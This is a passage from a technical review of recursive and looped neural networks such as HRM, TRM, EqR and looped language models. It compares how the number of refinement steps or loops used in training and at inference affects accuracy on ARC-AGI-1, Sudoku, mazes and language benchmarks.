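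Training compute may also differ between the two models. A puzzle that stays in the batch for 16 steps produces 16 weight updates. The 16-step model therefore had more updates if both models drew the same number of puzzles, or saw fewer distinct puzzles if both had the same number of updates. ARC Prize does not report which it held equal. One result suggests that the number of steps per puzzle is not critical, because accuracy was a few points higher when learned halting cut the steps during training than with a fixed 16.

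### Why refinement in training could improve the first answer

Because every step has its own loss, even the first step is trained to predict the whole grid. This can't be the full explanation, because the one-step model has the same loss and spends all its training on first steps. HRM averaged fewer than two steps per training Sudoku, so first steps made up more than half of its training. The 16-step model is therefore trained less on first answers than the one-step model, but its first answers on ARC are better.

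The difference must therefore come from the later steps. Each starts from a partly correct solution and has the same target, so one puzzle becomes several training problems for the same weights, some easier than the original. This could improve even a single step, because one HRM step consists of six network calls and only the last two carry gradients. The first four leave a rough state for the last two to finish, and later refinement steps train the network to finish rough states.

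Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, offer a related explanation. They compare HRM's training with that of consistency models, image generators that learn to turn a noisy image directly into the clean one. HRM likewise learns to go from an intermediate state straight to the final answer. Consistency models can produce good images in two to four steps, and a trained HRM could solve Sudokus in as few. The comparison fits the ARC result, but Ge and colleagues did not test it by removing the intermediate states.

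Refinement in training may also reduce memorising. *Random Recursive Models* reports that its model memorised the Sudoku-Extreme training puzzles and did poorly on new ones when trained without refinement steps. That experiment removed both the loss at every step and the practice on partly solved states, so it can't show which one mattered.

ARC Prize's experiments tested two other explanations, the two-speed design and learned halting, and neither accounts for much of the gain. None of these studies trained the same model with a loss only after the last step or gave it partly solved states from another source. Ren and Liu came closest by adding partly filled Sudokus to HRM's training data, but they measured the resulting five-point gain after a full run, not after the first step.

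ARC Prize left open whether the halting mechanism could also raise accuracy at inference. Ge and colleagues tested this on Sudoku by stopping HRM on each puzzle once the halting score passed a threshold. Running every puzzle for the maximum number of steps still gave the best accuracy, so the later steps help somewhat there, even though HRM solves many puzzles early.

### TRM on ARC-AGI-1

TRM also reaches most of its ARC-AGI-1 score early. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) took the TRM weights that ARC Prize had used to verify the model and ran them on the 400 public evaluation tasks, counting only the model's top answer. Accuracy was 38.25% after step 1 and 40.50% at step 4, the training limit, and running up to six steps did not change it.

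The gain of 2.25 points after the first step equals nine of the 400 tasks. The same weights scored 40.00% at their normal depth in another of the paper's experiments, so differences of half a point mean little.

A "step" in this study is probably one of TRM's inner updates to its reasoning state z, not one of its 16 refinement steps. Roye-Azar and colleagues describe the training limit as four latent cycles, compared with six in the original paper's strongest model, and those numbers match the inner updates. The released code uses four inner updates on ARC, as *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* also found when its replication copied the setting by accident. If so, the study varied the amount of work inside each refinement step and did not measure how many refinement steps TRM needs.

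Voting raised accuracy far more than these steps did. TRM solved 29.25% of tasks with one run on each original task and 40.00% with a vote over 1,000 altered copies, a gain of 10.75 points. The accuracies for each step all include this vote, and the vote may hide gains that a single run would show.

ARC Prize had described the effect of voting on HRM as limited, which seems to conflict with this result. But Roye-Azar and colleagues compared 1,000 copies with one, while ARC Prize varied the size of the pool, and the gain levels off quickly as the pool grows. ARC Prize also found that altered copies matter more in training than in voting. HRM came close to its best score with 300 copies of each task instead of 1,000, and within about four points of it with 30. Models trained with many copies lost much less when they voted over a small pool.

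Roye-Azar and colleagues also tested the learned vector that identifies each task. In one run they replaced the correct identifier with the same blank one for every task, and in another they used a random wrong one. Accuracy fell from 40% to zero both times, with the grids, weights and voting unchanged. They suggest that the identifier works as a key that retrieves a stored program for the task, though they did not look inside the model to check.

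This dependence helps explain why extra steps add so little on ARC. HRM and TRM don't see a task's example pairs when they answer, so they have to learn its rule during training. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the example pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks, leaving out 560 other tasks, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full training set. Much of the work the benchmark is meant to test therefore happens during training. If the model has learned the wrong rule, more refinement steps will only apply it again.

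Sudoku is different because every puzzle has the same rules but needs its own chain of deductions. Extra steps therefore have more to do, which is consistent with TRM's large gains on Sudoku from longer runs. ARC Prize's conclusion about training and inference is well supported for ARC-AGI-1, but its experiments don't cover problems like Sudoku.

### Running models above and below their training depth

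A fuller test trains several models at different depths and runs each at several depths. *Random Recursive Models* does this with a model that keeps a small pool of layers, usually two, and picks one at random for every layer application. On Sudoku and ARC, the model also uses refinement steps, each with a fixed number of layer applications. On mazes and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs to classify, the model has no refinement steps and a single loss at the end of the run.

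Its ARC-AGI-1 results include a combination of training and inference depth like the one missing from ARC Prize's table. A model trained with 8 applications per refinement step scored 42.67% when run with 8 and 42.79% when run with 15. A model of the same size trained and run with 15 scored 47.38%. Extra inference compute alone therefore added 0.1 percentage points, while training at the greater depth added another 4.6 with the same inference compute per answer.

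Some of that 4.6-point gain depends on the gradients. Another model, trained with 15 applications but no gradients through the first five, reached only 43.79%, and running it with 21 applications did not change its score. Each figure comes from one trained model. The reported spreads, at most 0.3 points, cover only the random choice of layers at inference, not variation between training runs.

The best model was trained with up to 32 refinement steps. Running it with two steps at inference used a sixteenth of the compute and lowered its score only from 47.38% to 45.79%. This agrees with ARC Prize's finding for HRM.

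Running models past their training depth improved accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard. The Sudoku model, trained with 21 applications per refinement step, improved from 87.2% to 89.2% when run with 32. The maze model, trained with 16 applications in all, improved from 82.9% to 87.1% when run with 24. Maze models trained with 12 and 20 applications also improved past their training depth before levelling off.

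The maze gain probably doesn't contradict the earlier evidence that extra steps don't help TRM on mazes, because the two models work at very different depths. One refinement step of TRM on a maze takes 30 layer applications, more than the 28 in the random-layer model's longest run. TRM finds most of its maze routes by the third step, so it has probably passed the depth at which the random-layer model is still improving.

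On CIFAR-10, the model trained with 8 applications kept its accuracy when run with 12 but lost some when run with more. The model trained with 16 stayed stable up to 24 but gained almost no accuracy.

Accuracy on both mazes and photographs fell when the models ran fewer refinement steps than in training, and it fell further as the gap grew. ARC Prize saw the opposite in HRM, which gave good answers after one step despite training with up to 16. This is likely because HRM was trained with a loss after every refinement step, while the maze and photograph models had a loss only after the last one, so their training didn't reward good answers at earlier steps.

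Looped language models trained with a fixed number of loops behave the same way. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) includes a three-layer language model trained to run its layers exactly twice. Its prediction error on new text was 3.07 with two loops, 3.26 with three and 4.29 with six. With one loop it was 4.74, compared with 3.11 for an ordinary three-layer model trained without looping. Training with a second loop therefore made the first pass much worse, whereas in HRM, training with refinement improved the first pass by more than 15 points.

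Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer*, provide the clearest comparison of training and inference loop counts for language models. Every layer in their models sees the output of the previous loop, which keeps training stable with up to 12 loops. They trained four models of 318 million parameters, with 3, 6, 9 and 12 loops, and placed the loss only after the last loop. They then ran each model with 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 loops and measured prediction error, a combined score on 21 groups of language tasks and average accuracy on five sets of test questions.

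Every model did best on all three measures when it ran the same number of loops it had trained with. The 9-loop model dropped sharply at 12 loops. The 6-loop model did worse at 9 loops and partly recovered at 12, but stayed below its score at 6. When training and inference used the same number of loops, average accuracy on the five question sets rose from 41.5% with 3 loops to 43.4% with 9, then fell with 12. Getting the benefit of 9 loops therefore requires training with 9 and running 9 for every answer.

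These differences are small, and Fu and colleagues trained only one model for each loop count. They also did not compare their models with an ordinary transformer that uses the same amount of compute.

| Model and problem | Training depth | Run for less | Run at training depth | Run for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, ARC-AGI-1 (ARC Prize) | 16 refinement steps | over 34% at 1 | about 39% | – |
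| Random-layer model, ARC-AGI-1 | 32 refinement steps | 45.8% at 2 | 47.4% | – |
| Random-layer model, ARC-AGI-1 | 8 applications per step | – | 42.7% | 42.8% at 15 |
| Random-layer model, Sudoku-Extreme | 21 applications per step | lower | 87.2% | 89.2% at 32 |
| Random-layer model, Maze-Hard | 16 applications | lower | 82.9% | 87.1% at 24 |
| Three-layer language model, prediction error | 2 loops | 4.74 at 1 | 3.07 | 3.26 at 3 |
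| Fully Looped Transformer, five question sets | 9 loops | lower | 43.4% | sharp drop at 12 |

The models in the first two rows were trained with a loss after every refinement step, and their accuracy drops little when they stop early. The models in the last three rows were trained without this loss and do worse when they stop early. The models also differ in data, size and design, so the pattern is only suggestive.

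*dLoop* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. It adds loops to a diffusion language model, which produces text by refining a whole passage instead of writing word by word. A version trained only with two extra loops became less accurate when it answered with none. A version trained with anything from zero to three extra loops remained usable at each of those depths. Training at varied depths did not extend the useful range to more loops here, although researchers also use it for that purpose. On school mathematics problems, accuracy was 79.2% with two extra loops, 78.2% with three, and between 78.1% and 78.4% with four and five, which the model had not trained with.

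## Can training teach a model to profit from extra steps?

Some models in the last comparison gained accuracy when run for more steps than in training and others lost it, but they differed in size, data and design as well as in training. Several groups have tried to produce the gain deliberately by changing the training, and sometimes the network, so that each extra step at inference adds more accuracy. This would be a positive interaction, as defined earlier.

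### Train on easy problems, run longer on hard ones

The idea is older than HRM. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks on easy examples of three kinds of problem, then tested them on harder examples with more iterations. The recurrent networks did better on the harder examples than ordinary networks. They took each answer from the iteration at which the network was most confident, so an answer could still be counted as correct if the network found the solution and lost it in a later iteration.

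Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that iterative networks often lose accuracy when they run too long, a problem they named overthinking. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) credits them with two remedies. Input recall feeds the original problem back into the network at every iteration, so the network cannot gradually lose it. TRM does this whenever it adds the puzzle x to an update of its reasoning state. Progressive training trains the network to improve partly finished states reached after a random number of iterations, which discourages it from learning behaviour that works only at one depth.

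Anil and colleagues (2022) studied equilibrium models, whose output is by definition a fixed point of the network, and proposed looking for path independence. A model is path independent if its final state depends on the problem and not on where the run started. A state that never occurred in training then does no harm, because the model still reaches the same final state. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) summarises Anil and colleagues' result as showing that path independence is associated with success on harder problems and requires shared weights and repeated access to the input.

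### Four kinds of landscape

Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, applied these ideas to a TRM-style model, which they call EqR. Their main diagnostic is the fixed-point residual:

r = ‖f(z; x) − z‖

Here z is the internal state, x the puzzle and f one update, so r is the distance the state moves in that update. r is zero at a fixed point, and computing it doesn't require the puzzle's solution.

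A small residual shows that a run has settled, which is different from being right. Huang and colleagues work out when the two coincide. Suppose that near a correct fixed point each update shrinks distances by at least a factor L, with L below 1. Suppose also that at the fixed point every correct digit outscores its closest rival by at least γ, and that these score gaps change by at most G per unit of distance. The state is then no further than r / (1 − L) from the fixed point, and the decoded answer is correct whenever

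r < (1 − L) · γ / G

The derivation assumes that the nearby fixed point is the correct one and not a spurious one.

To see which fixed points a model has, they started runs on 256 Sudokus from 512 random states and plotted where the runs ended. They sorted the results into four landscapes, and each calls for a different use of compute.

| Landscape for a given puzzle | What helps at inference |
|---|---|
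| No attractor decodes to the solution | Nothing; the weights have to change |
| Correct and wrong attractors coexist | Width, to start a run in the right region |
| One correct attractor that few starting states lead to | Width, and some depth to let weakly attracted runs settle |
| One broad correct attractor | Depth |

In Illouz's experiments, longer runs fixed 74% of TRM's Sudoku failures, so most of those failures belong in the last row of this scheme. Many of the PPBench failures belong in the middle two rows.

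Two changes to training are meant to move puzzles down the table. EqR starts every training run from fresh random numbers, whereas TRM always starts from the same ones. The same puzzle therefore appears with many starting states, and the loss penalises any that lead to a different answer. EqR also adds a little random noise ε at every update:

z ← z + (1 − λ)(f(z; x) − z) + βε

With λ = 0.05 the state moves 95% of the way to the network's output, and β = 0.01 keeps the noise small. PTRM adds noise to a trained model to get varied attempts, whereas EqR adds it during training, so the network has to learn to recover from it.

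### What the two changes added

On Sudoku, EqR and TRM each have 5 million parameters. For mazes, Huang and colleagues built new 30×30 puzzles with exactly one shortest route. They used a very small model (one layer, 128 numbers per cell) because larger ones solved nearly everything.

| Model | Steps | Starting states | Sudoku-Extreme | New mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM-style baseline | 16 | 1 | 84.8% | 44.9% |
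| + random starting states | 16 | 1 | 86.0% | 68.6% |
| + random starting states and noise (EqR) | 16 | 1 | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| EqR | 64 | 1 | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| EqR | 64 | 128 | 99.8% | 93.0% |

At the standard depth of 16, the training changes raise average Sudoku accuracy from 84.3% to 86.2% over five training runs of each model. The gain is probably real, because the standard deviations are about half a point. On the mazes, the changes raise accuracy by 37 points, from a baseline that was far from solving the task.

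The changes may not make further steps more valuable. EqR gained 6.6 points on Sudoku between 16 and 64 steps, while Illouz's ordinary TRM gained 6.9 over the same range. Huang and colleagues don't list their own baseline's score at 64 steps, but they report that on a random sample of 2,048 test puzzles, EqR reached 93% in 3.76 times fewer steps than the baseline. EqR scored 84.3% on that sample at 16 steps, 90.9% at 64, 94.6% at 256 and 96.1% at 1,024. By interpolation, it reaches 93% after about 140 steps, so the baseline needs about 530. At 530 steps EqR scores roughly 95.4%, a lead of about 2.4 points, compared with 2.3 points at 16 steps.

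On Sudoku, EqR starts with higher accuracy than the baseline and gains about the same number of percentage points from extra steps. Its lead does grow when measured by failures, from 13% fewer than the baseline at 16 steps to about a third fewer at 530.

No training run went past 16 steps, yet accuracy was still rising at 1,024 steps, a run that passes through about 43,000 layers. Letting the halting head stop each run early cut the average to 59 steps and lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 95.3%.

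The 99.8% comes from a different setting, 128 runs of 64 steps, which takes 512 standard passes per puzzle. GAR reached 99.4% on ordinary TRM weights with an average of two passes, though on a smaller test set. The same 128 runs of 64 steps scored only 97.9% on the 2,048-puzzle sample. Chance can't explain the difference, because a 0.2% failure rate would leave about four puzzles in the sample unsolved, and the actual number was 43. Huang and colleagues don't explain it.

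The training changes seem to matter for choosing among runs. EqR returns the answer from the run with the smallest average residual over its last three steps. With baseline TRM weights, this rule could do worse than a majority vote because some runs settle firmly on wrong grids. After the training changes, it needed fewer runs than voting and reached a higher maximum accuracy. So the residual could usefully replace the halting head only once training had made most settled states correct.

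Labels that include only one of several correct answers can remove these gains. When Huang and colleagues trained on the original mazes, whose labels give a single route, extra steps left accuracy flat or slightly lower, and random starting states and noise became counterproductive. They attribute this to the loss, which treats one valid route as right and the others as errors, so the model forms several weak attractors that compete. This explanation fits the earlier maze results, where neither longer runs nor fresh attempts helped TRM much.

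### Controls without recursion

Huang and colleagues also checked how much of the accuracy depends on applying the same weights repeatedly. They started with an ordinary network, added the model's components one at a time, and tested each version on Sudoku-Extreme.

| Version | Parameters | Layers per answer | Training puzzles | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 separate blocks | 105.6M | 42 | 93.8% | 2.6% |
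| 2 blocks, repeated 21 times | 5.03M | 42 | 94.5% | 32.6% |
| + 16 refinement steps, weight update after each | 5.03M | 672 | 94.9% | 74.7% |
| + two states instead of one | 5.03M | 672 | 99.3% | 76.5% |
| + learned halting during training | 5.03M | 672 | 82.2% | 84.8% |

The ordinary network memorises the training puzzles but solves almost no new ones. Versions with 4, 16 and 64 layers scored between 1.8% and 2.6% on Sudoku and zero on mazes, and other learning rates did not help. Repetition alone raises accuracy by 30 points, with the same number of layers and a twentieth of the parameters.

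The third row combines more steps with a particular way of training them, and a comparison at 16 steps separates the two. The model scored 51.8% with a loss only after the last step, 47.1% with a loss at every step but a single weight update at the end, and 74.7% with a weight update after every step. ARC Prize's experiments on HRM had left open whether a loss at every step is what matters. On Sudoku, the updates between steps appear to matter more. Updating after every step also gives the model 16 weight updates for each one the others get.

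Huang and colleagues suggest that early states are too unsettled to give a useful error signal, and that later steps should run on weights already updated on the earlier ones. Limiting the losses to steps 12 to 16 raised the single-update version's accuracy to 57.5%, which supports the point about early states.

The rule for halting during training also affects accuracy. Removing each puzzle from the batch as soon as its answer was actually correct, instead of using the learned halting head, cut accuracy from 84.8% to 13.6%. The number of training steps per puzzle fell towards one, and the model overfitted.

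### A loss only at the end

Hakimi (2026), in *Form Follows Function*, argues against a loss at every step because it rewards a model for looking right early, when a half-finished and inconsistent grid might be a better route to the solution. Hakimi's Recursive Stem Model (RSM) keeps TRM's shared network and two states but has a loss only at the end of the run. The earlier cycles run without gradients and produce a state for the final cycle to improve.

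RSM's training starts with few cycles and adds more, up to about 20. Adding depth made the loss jump, so Hakimi randomly chose whether gradients reached back one cycle or two, choosing one in 99% of the Sudoku updates. RSM trained at its greatest depth for only about 5% of the updates. At inference Hakimi ran it for up to about 20,000 cycles, a thousand times its maximum training depth, and its accuracy did not fall. It reached 97.5% on Sudoku-Extreme and about 80% on Maze-Hard.

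RSM uses TRM's network, so it is a change in training. The 97.5% is weak evidence for RSM's training schedule, because Glass and colleagues found that this result depends on training with millions of distinct puzzles. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, a loss only at the end also did 23 points worse than updates after every step, though without RSM's gradual deepening. Hakimi had a total budget of 50 dollars, calls the work a concept paper and ran no systematic ablations. RSM's stability is the more interesting result, because it shows that a model can keep its answers stable far past its training depth without being trained with a loss at every step.

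### Changing the network between steps

Two other models that run very deep have about 7 million parameters, like the attention version of TRM, but a different architecture. Their gains therefore combine the effects of the new training and the new architecture.

*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) changes where the network rescales its numbers to keep them in range. TRM rescales the state after each layer has added its output. This keeps the state bounded over many loops but weakens the signal that passes through them. The paper's model, FPRM, rescales only what each layer reads. This alone would let the state grow with every loop, so FPRM also uses learned multipliers to shrink the old state before the new output is added. FPRM has one state instead of two and stops looping when that state barely changes.

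Some runs circle a fixed point without reaching it. FPRM handles this by damping, which moves the state only a fraction η of the way to the network's output:

z ← η f(z; x) + (1 − η) z

Damping does not move the fixed points, because if f(z; x) = z then the mixture is also z. If one update multiplies a small displacement near a fixed point by μ, the damped update multiplies it by 1 + η(μ − 1). Without damping, μ = −1.2 makes every update overshoot the fixed point and land 20% farther away on the other side. With η = 0.5 the multiplier becomes −0.1, so one step cuts the displacement to a tenth of its size. The method lowers η during a run whenever the residual stops improving. It works only if the real part of every such multiplier is below 1, so it stops oscillation but cannot keep a run at a fixed point where updates push states directly away.

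FPRM scored 94.2% on Sudoku-Extreme and 87.0% on Maze-Hard, against published scores of 74.7% and 85.3% for the attention version of TRM. Movahedi and colleagues also trained an FPRM that rescales in TRM's way. Extra steps helped that version too, but its accuracy stopped rising after about half as much compute as the original FPRM's, so changing where the network rescales roughly doubled the useful depth.

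On another task, the model has to track the result of a sequence of permutations. After training on sequences of length 32, FPRM scored 98.1% on sequences of length 128 and TRM scored 45.8%. Adding a small convolution, which lets neighbouring positions exchange information, raised TRM's score to 91.4%. Most of TRM's shortfall came from a mismatch between the network and the task, which more steps would not have fixed.

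Li and colleagues changed what passes from one step to the next. In TRM the newest output replaces the old state entirely, so one bad update can erase a correct deduction. Their model, InfiLoop, keeps a weighted average of everything it has produced:

h ← h + γ (z − h), with γ = e / (βD + e)

Here h is the running state and z is the newest output. The network computes a score e for each new output, D is the accumulated score of the earlier ones, and β (below 1) makes old outputs count for less. A high score pushes γ towards 1, so the new output mostly replaces the state, while a low score leaves the state nearly unchanged. The model stores only the running totals, so memory does not grow with the number of steps. Each of the two loops needs 513 extra parameters. InfiLoop also includes a small convolution that TRM lacks.

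While a puzzle was unsolved, γ averaged about 0.40. It jumped to 0.91 at the update that completed the puzzle, then fell back to 0.56, its value when all outputs score equally. The scorer was given no labels showing which grids were correct. A version trained without the score, which weights outputs by age alone when averaging them, reached 84.1%, compared with 90.9% for InfiLoop, so the score adds nearly seven points.

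Li and colleagues ran three models to 24,960 layers, equivalent to nearly 600 of TRM's refinement steps, on the same sample of Sudoku-Extreme.

| Layers per answer | InfiLoop | FPRM | TRM, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,744 | 92.4% | 90.1% | – |
| 24,960 | 92.74% | 91.63% | 83.65% |

InfiLoop had already reached 90.9% at 1,872 layers, and using thirteen times the compute added less than two points. Most of its nine-point lead over TRM at the largest layer count was already present early on. Li and colleagues also list 97.9% as InfiLoop's headline result on this benchmark. No run in the sweep reached that figure, and they do not explain the gap.

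Li and colleagues' evidence that TRM overthinks is less settled. In one experiment, an attention TRM peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers and fell to 58.1% by 1,872. It had lost about a fifth of its solutions 36 updates after finding them. Krishna and colleagues saw almost no overthinking in two attention TRMs that ran for 512 steps on harder Sudokus. The likely reason is that Li and colleagues used a different loop. Their layer counts imply 12 reasoning updates for every answer update at inference, whereas the standard recipe trains with six. The TRM may have lost answers because this changed the computation as well as lengthening it. InfiLoop also trained with six but kept every solution in the same test, so it is more tolerant of changes to the loop.

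### An interaction from published scores

Viakhirev and colleagues come closest to filling all four cells of the comparison. They trained small recurrent models on easy problems and tested them on harder ones of the same size, so that only the amount of reasoning grew. The training Sudokus had 20%, 35% or 50% of their squares blank, and the test Sudokus had more. They trained every model with 16 steps on 800 puzzles per level, without shuffled copies.

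Their training change is one extra term in the loss, which penalises the size of the state's last move:

penalty = ‖z_T − z_(T−1)‖

The penalty teaches the model to make its answer a fixed point. The control model has the same architecture, data and training schedule but no penalty. Each figure below is an average over about 20 training runs and comes from the easiest Sudoku level that was harder than any in training.

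| Accuracy on harder Sudokus | 16 steps | Best depth up to 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Twin without the penalty | 1% | 3% |
| Model with the penalty | 19% | 34% |

Extra steps alone raise accuracy from 1 to 3, a gain of 2 points, and the new training alone raises it from 1 to 19, a gain of 18. Together they raise it from 1 to 34, a gain of 33 points. That is 13 points more than the two separate gains combined, and this difference is the interaction.

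The size of that figure should be treated with caution. Viakhirev and colleagues picked the best depth for each run on the test puzzles, which biases the right-hand column upward. The twin had barely learned to solve these puzzles, so extra steps had little to build on. The team also accepted any legal grid as correct, and only about 6% of the puzzles at this level have a unique solution. The model matched the reference grid on about the same share of puzzles.

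The effect of the penalty also depends on the task. In finding which nodes of a graph are reachable, the twin without the penalty did slightly better at its best depth, 97% against 92%. But it lost up to 37 points by step 128, while the model with the penalty lost nothing. On long additions, adding the penalty to a plain recurrent network raised accuracy from 12% to 88% on carries longer than those it had trained on.

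Extra steps can't change an answer if the total length of the state's remaining moves is less than its distance to the nearest state that decodes differently. This is true of wrong answers as well as right ones. Among the 164 runs that had learned their task, 17 had states that settled, and none of those lost more than 0.4 points at greater depth. Of the runs whose states drifted, 22% lost more than ten points, as did 30% of the runs between settling and drifting.

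The penalty has to act on the internal state. When Viakhirev and colleagues penalised only changes in the decoded answer, accuracy on the harder Sudokus was zero. The penalty also didn't suit every architecture. With it, a deep equilibrium model stopped fitting even its training data in all ten runs. Their own small versions of EqR and FPRM gained at most a point from extra steps on these Sudokus, far less than the original teams report. But they trained those versions on at most a few thousand puzzles, while the original recipes use about a million shuffled ones. More data didn't always help, though. Adding shuffled copies to the training data of their best model cut its score on the harder Sudokus from 34% to 5%.

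Training depth still mattered with the penalty in place. The version trained with 32 steps scored 43% when run for 32 steps, higher than the 16-step version scored at any depth up to 128. Running the 32-step version for 128 steps added another five points.

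## Do language models show the same pattern?

Puzzle solvers such as TRM rewrite a whole grid at every refinement step, while a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. In an ordinary model, which researchers call dense, each token passes through every layer once. A looped language model sends each token through some of its layers several times, with the same weights, before choosing the next token.

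### What a loop costs

Suppose a model has N layers and passes each token through m of them a second time. The cost per token rises by a factor of

c = (N + m) / N

Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, measured this overhead on Qwen3.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Their smallest model has 24 layers and repeats six of them, so c is 1.25. On one graphics processor, each token took 1.23 times as long as without the repeats, and throughput at full load was 23% lower.

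Loops also use memory. For each token in the text, a model stores vectors called keys and values in every layer and uses them to process later tokens. Each extra pass through a layer adds another set, so the looped model stored a third more per token. But loops save memory on weights. *Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) compared a 24-layer model that ran three loops with a dense 72-layer model. Both generated text at about the same speed and needed the same amount of memory for keys and values. The looped model's weights took up 4.6 gigabytes less, which left room on the processor for 30 long texts at once instead of 28.

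### Loops learned during pretraining

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens in 2025. According to the survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), its first and last layers run once, while a block of four middle layers repeats and receives an encoding of the input on every loop. The loss is computed only on the last loop's output. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* that Huginn's training draws the number of loops at random, with an average of 32, and carries gradients back through at most the last eight.

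On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, Huginn scored 58.54% with 8 loops, 64.67% with 16 and 65.21% with 32. The first doubling added about six points and the second about half a point. All three loop counts are within the range Huginn trained on, so these results don't show whether running more loops than it did in training would improve its accuracy.

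Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro, which has versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro repeats its entire stack of layers. After each loop, a small output called the exit gate gives the probability of stopping there, and the loss weights each loop's prediction by that probability. Zhu and colleagues began with eight loops but cut the number to four after the loss spiked. Ouro competes with dense models several times its size, but those models trained on different data, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the result comes from looping.

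Training can still change what Ouro does with its loops. Williams and Tureci used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, and applied the reward to the predictions of every loop instead of only the last. According to Le and colleagues, this raised the 2.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 71.6% to 86.0%, with the same number of weights and the same limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. That limit is tight for a model that writes out long reasoning, so part of the gain may come from shorter answers. Marchenko and colleagues tried the method on their own looped models. An early version, which solved about 30% of its practice attempts, gained twelve points on school mathematics, but a later version that already solved three quarters of them gained nothing on MATH.

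### The same weights at one to four loops

Marchenko and colleagues also ran the controlled comparison that Ouro lacks. They trained LoopLM, a 1.4-billion-parameter model with four loops, and two dense models on the same 310 billion tokens. One dense model has as many parameters as LoopLM, and the other has 3.9 billion and uses as much compute per token as LoopLM does with three loops. They then ran LoopLM with one, two, three and four loops, using the same weights each time.

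| Test | Dense, 1.4B | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | Dense, 3.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 69.1 | 60.7 | 76.5 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 54.1 | 44.2 | 60.9 | 63.6 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| DROP (reading with calculation) | 38.6 | 22.2 | 45.0 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 46.5 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 58.2 |
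| HellaSwag | 57.3 | 51.0 | 56.9 | 58.9 | 59.3 | 67.9 |

With one loop, LoopLM scored below its dense counterpart on all 12 tests, but training HRM with refinement improved its first answer on ARC-AGI-1. Both models have a loss after every loop, so that alone does not produce good first answers. The weights in the loss may explain the difference. In a larger LoopLM run with the same settings, the exit gate gave the first loop only 15% of the probability, so that loop's prediction counted for little in training. By comparison, more than half of HRM's Sudoku training was on first steps.

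LoopLM therefore benefits from its looped training only when it runs the loops. On GSM8K, it scored 14 points above its dense twin with four loops but 8.5 points below it with one. The dense twin has no four-loop score, but it would probably do no better than with one loop, because a model trained without loops usually loses accuracy when its layers repeat. When Sukthanker and Cameron repeated seven layers of an already trained 8-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 76.3% to 54.0%. If the twin gained nothing from extra loops, the interaction on GSM8K would be about 23 points, far larger than any in the puzzle experiments.

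The larger dense model matched or beat three-loop LoopLM on every test. Its lead was about a point or less in mathematics and reading, and up to nine points in knowledge and common sense. Extra parameters probably help a model store facts, which looping cannot add. LoopLM also took about 1.4 times as much compute to train as the larger model. Marchenko and colleagues trained each model once, so gaps of a point or two are uncertain.

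Loops beyond the fourth made little difference. In a separate run with eight loops, each of the last four changed the prediction error by about 0.01 or less.

A fault in training can also remove the loops' benefit while the loss curve still looks normal. Early in training, the exit gate sometimes assigned nearly all its probability to the first loop. The later loops then got almost no gradient, and the model continued training like an ordinary one. Marchenko and colleagues prevented this by raising the learning rate gradually at the start and by penalising the gate more strongly for uneven probabilities.

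### The case for a single extra loop

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoopCoder-v2*, found a much sharper limit. They trained four versions of a 7-billion-parameter programming model on 18 trillion tokens, with one, two, three and four loops, and ran each with the same number of loops as in training. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in software projects, the versions scored 43.0%, 64.4%, 27.6% and 22.4%. The two-loop version scored 21 points higher than the one-loop version, but the three-loop version scored 15 points lower. Across all ten of their tests, the averages were 38.0, 46.5, 36.9 and 34.3.

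These models use an unusual kind of loop that runs in parallel. An ordinary second loop has to wait for the first to finish. Here the second loop reads the token's own encoding plus the first loop's state for the *previous* token, which the model has already computed:

input to loop r at position i = encoding(i) + state(r − 1, position i − 1)

All loops can therefore run at the same time, so a token takes about as long as in a dense model, though the total computation still grows. But every loop after the first works from a neighbouring token's state. Yang and colleagues argue that this mismatch does about the same harm at each loop while the benefit shrinks, so the harm outweighs the benefit after the second loop.

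The benefit shrinks by some of their measures. In the four-loop model, each token's state varied less across the text after the second loop, and attention, the mechanism by which tokens read each other, changed little. But the amount by which each loop changed the prediction fell only from 1.75 to 1.32, then rose to 1.58, which they attribute to the last loop preparing the output. They also report that the mismatch exceeds the gain by a factor of 30 to 45, but that ratio means little because one is a distance between states and the other is a difference between probability distributions. The collapse at three loops is real but specific to this design, since LoopLM's ordinary loops kept helping through the third.

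### How much is one repetition worth?

Comparisons at a single size can't show whether a loop is a good use of compute in general. To test this, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 models in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* Each model performs 20 layers of computation per token. The first two and last two layers run once, and the middle 16 are either separate layers or a shared block of eight, four or two layers that runs two, four or eight times, respectively. At equal width, all the models use about the same amount of compute, but the looped ones have up to 3.2 times fewer parameters.

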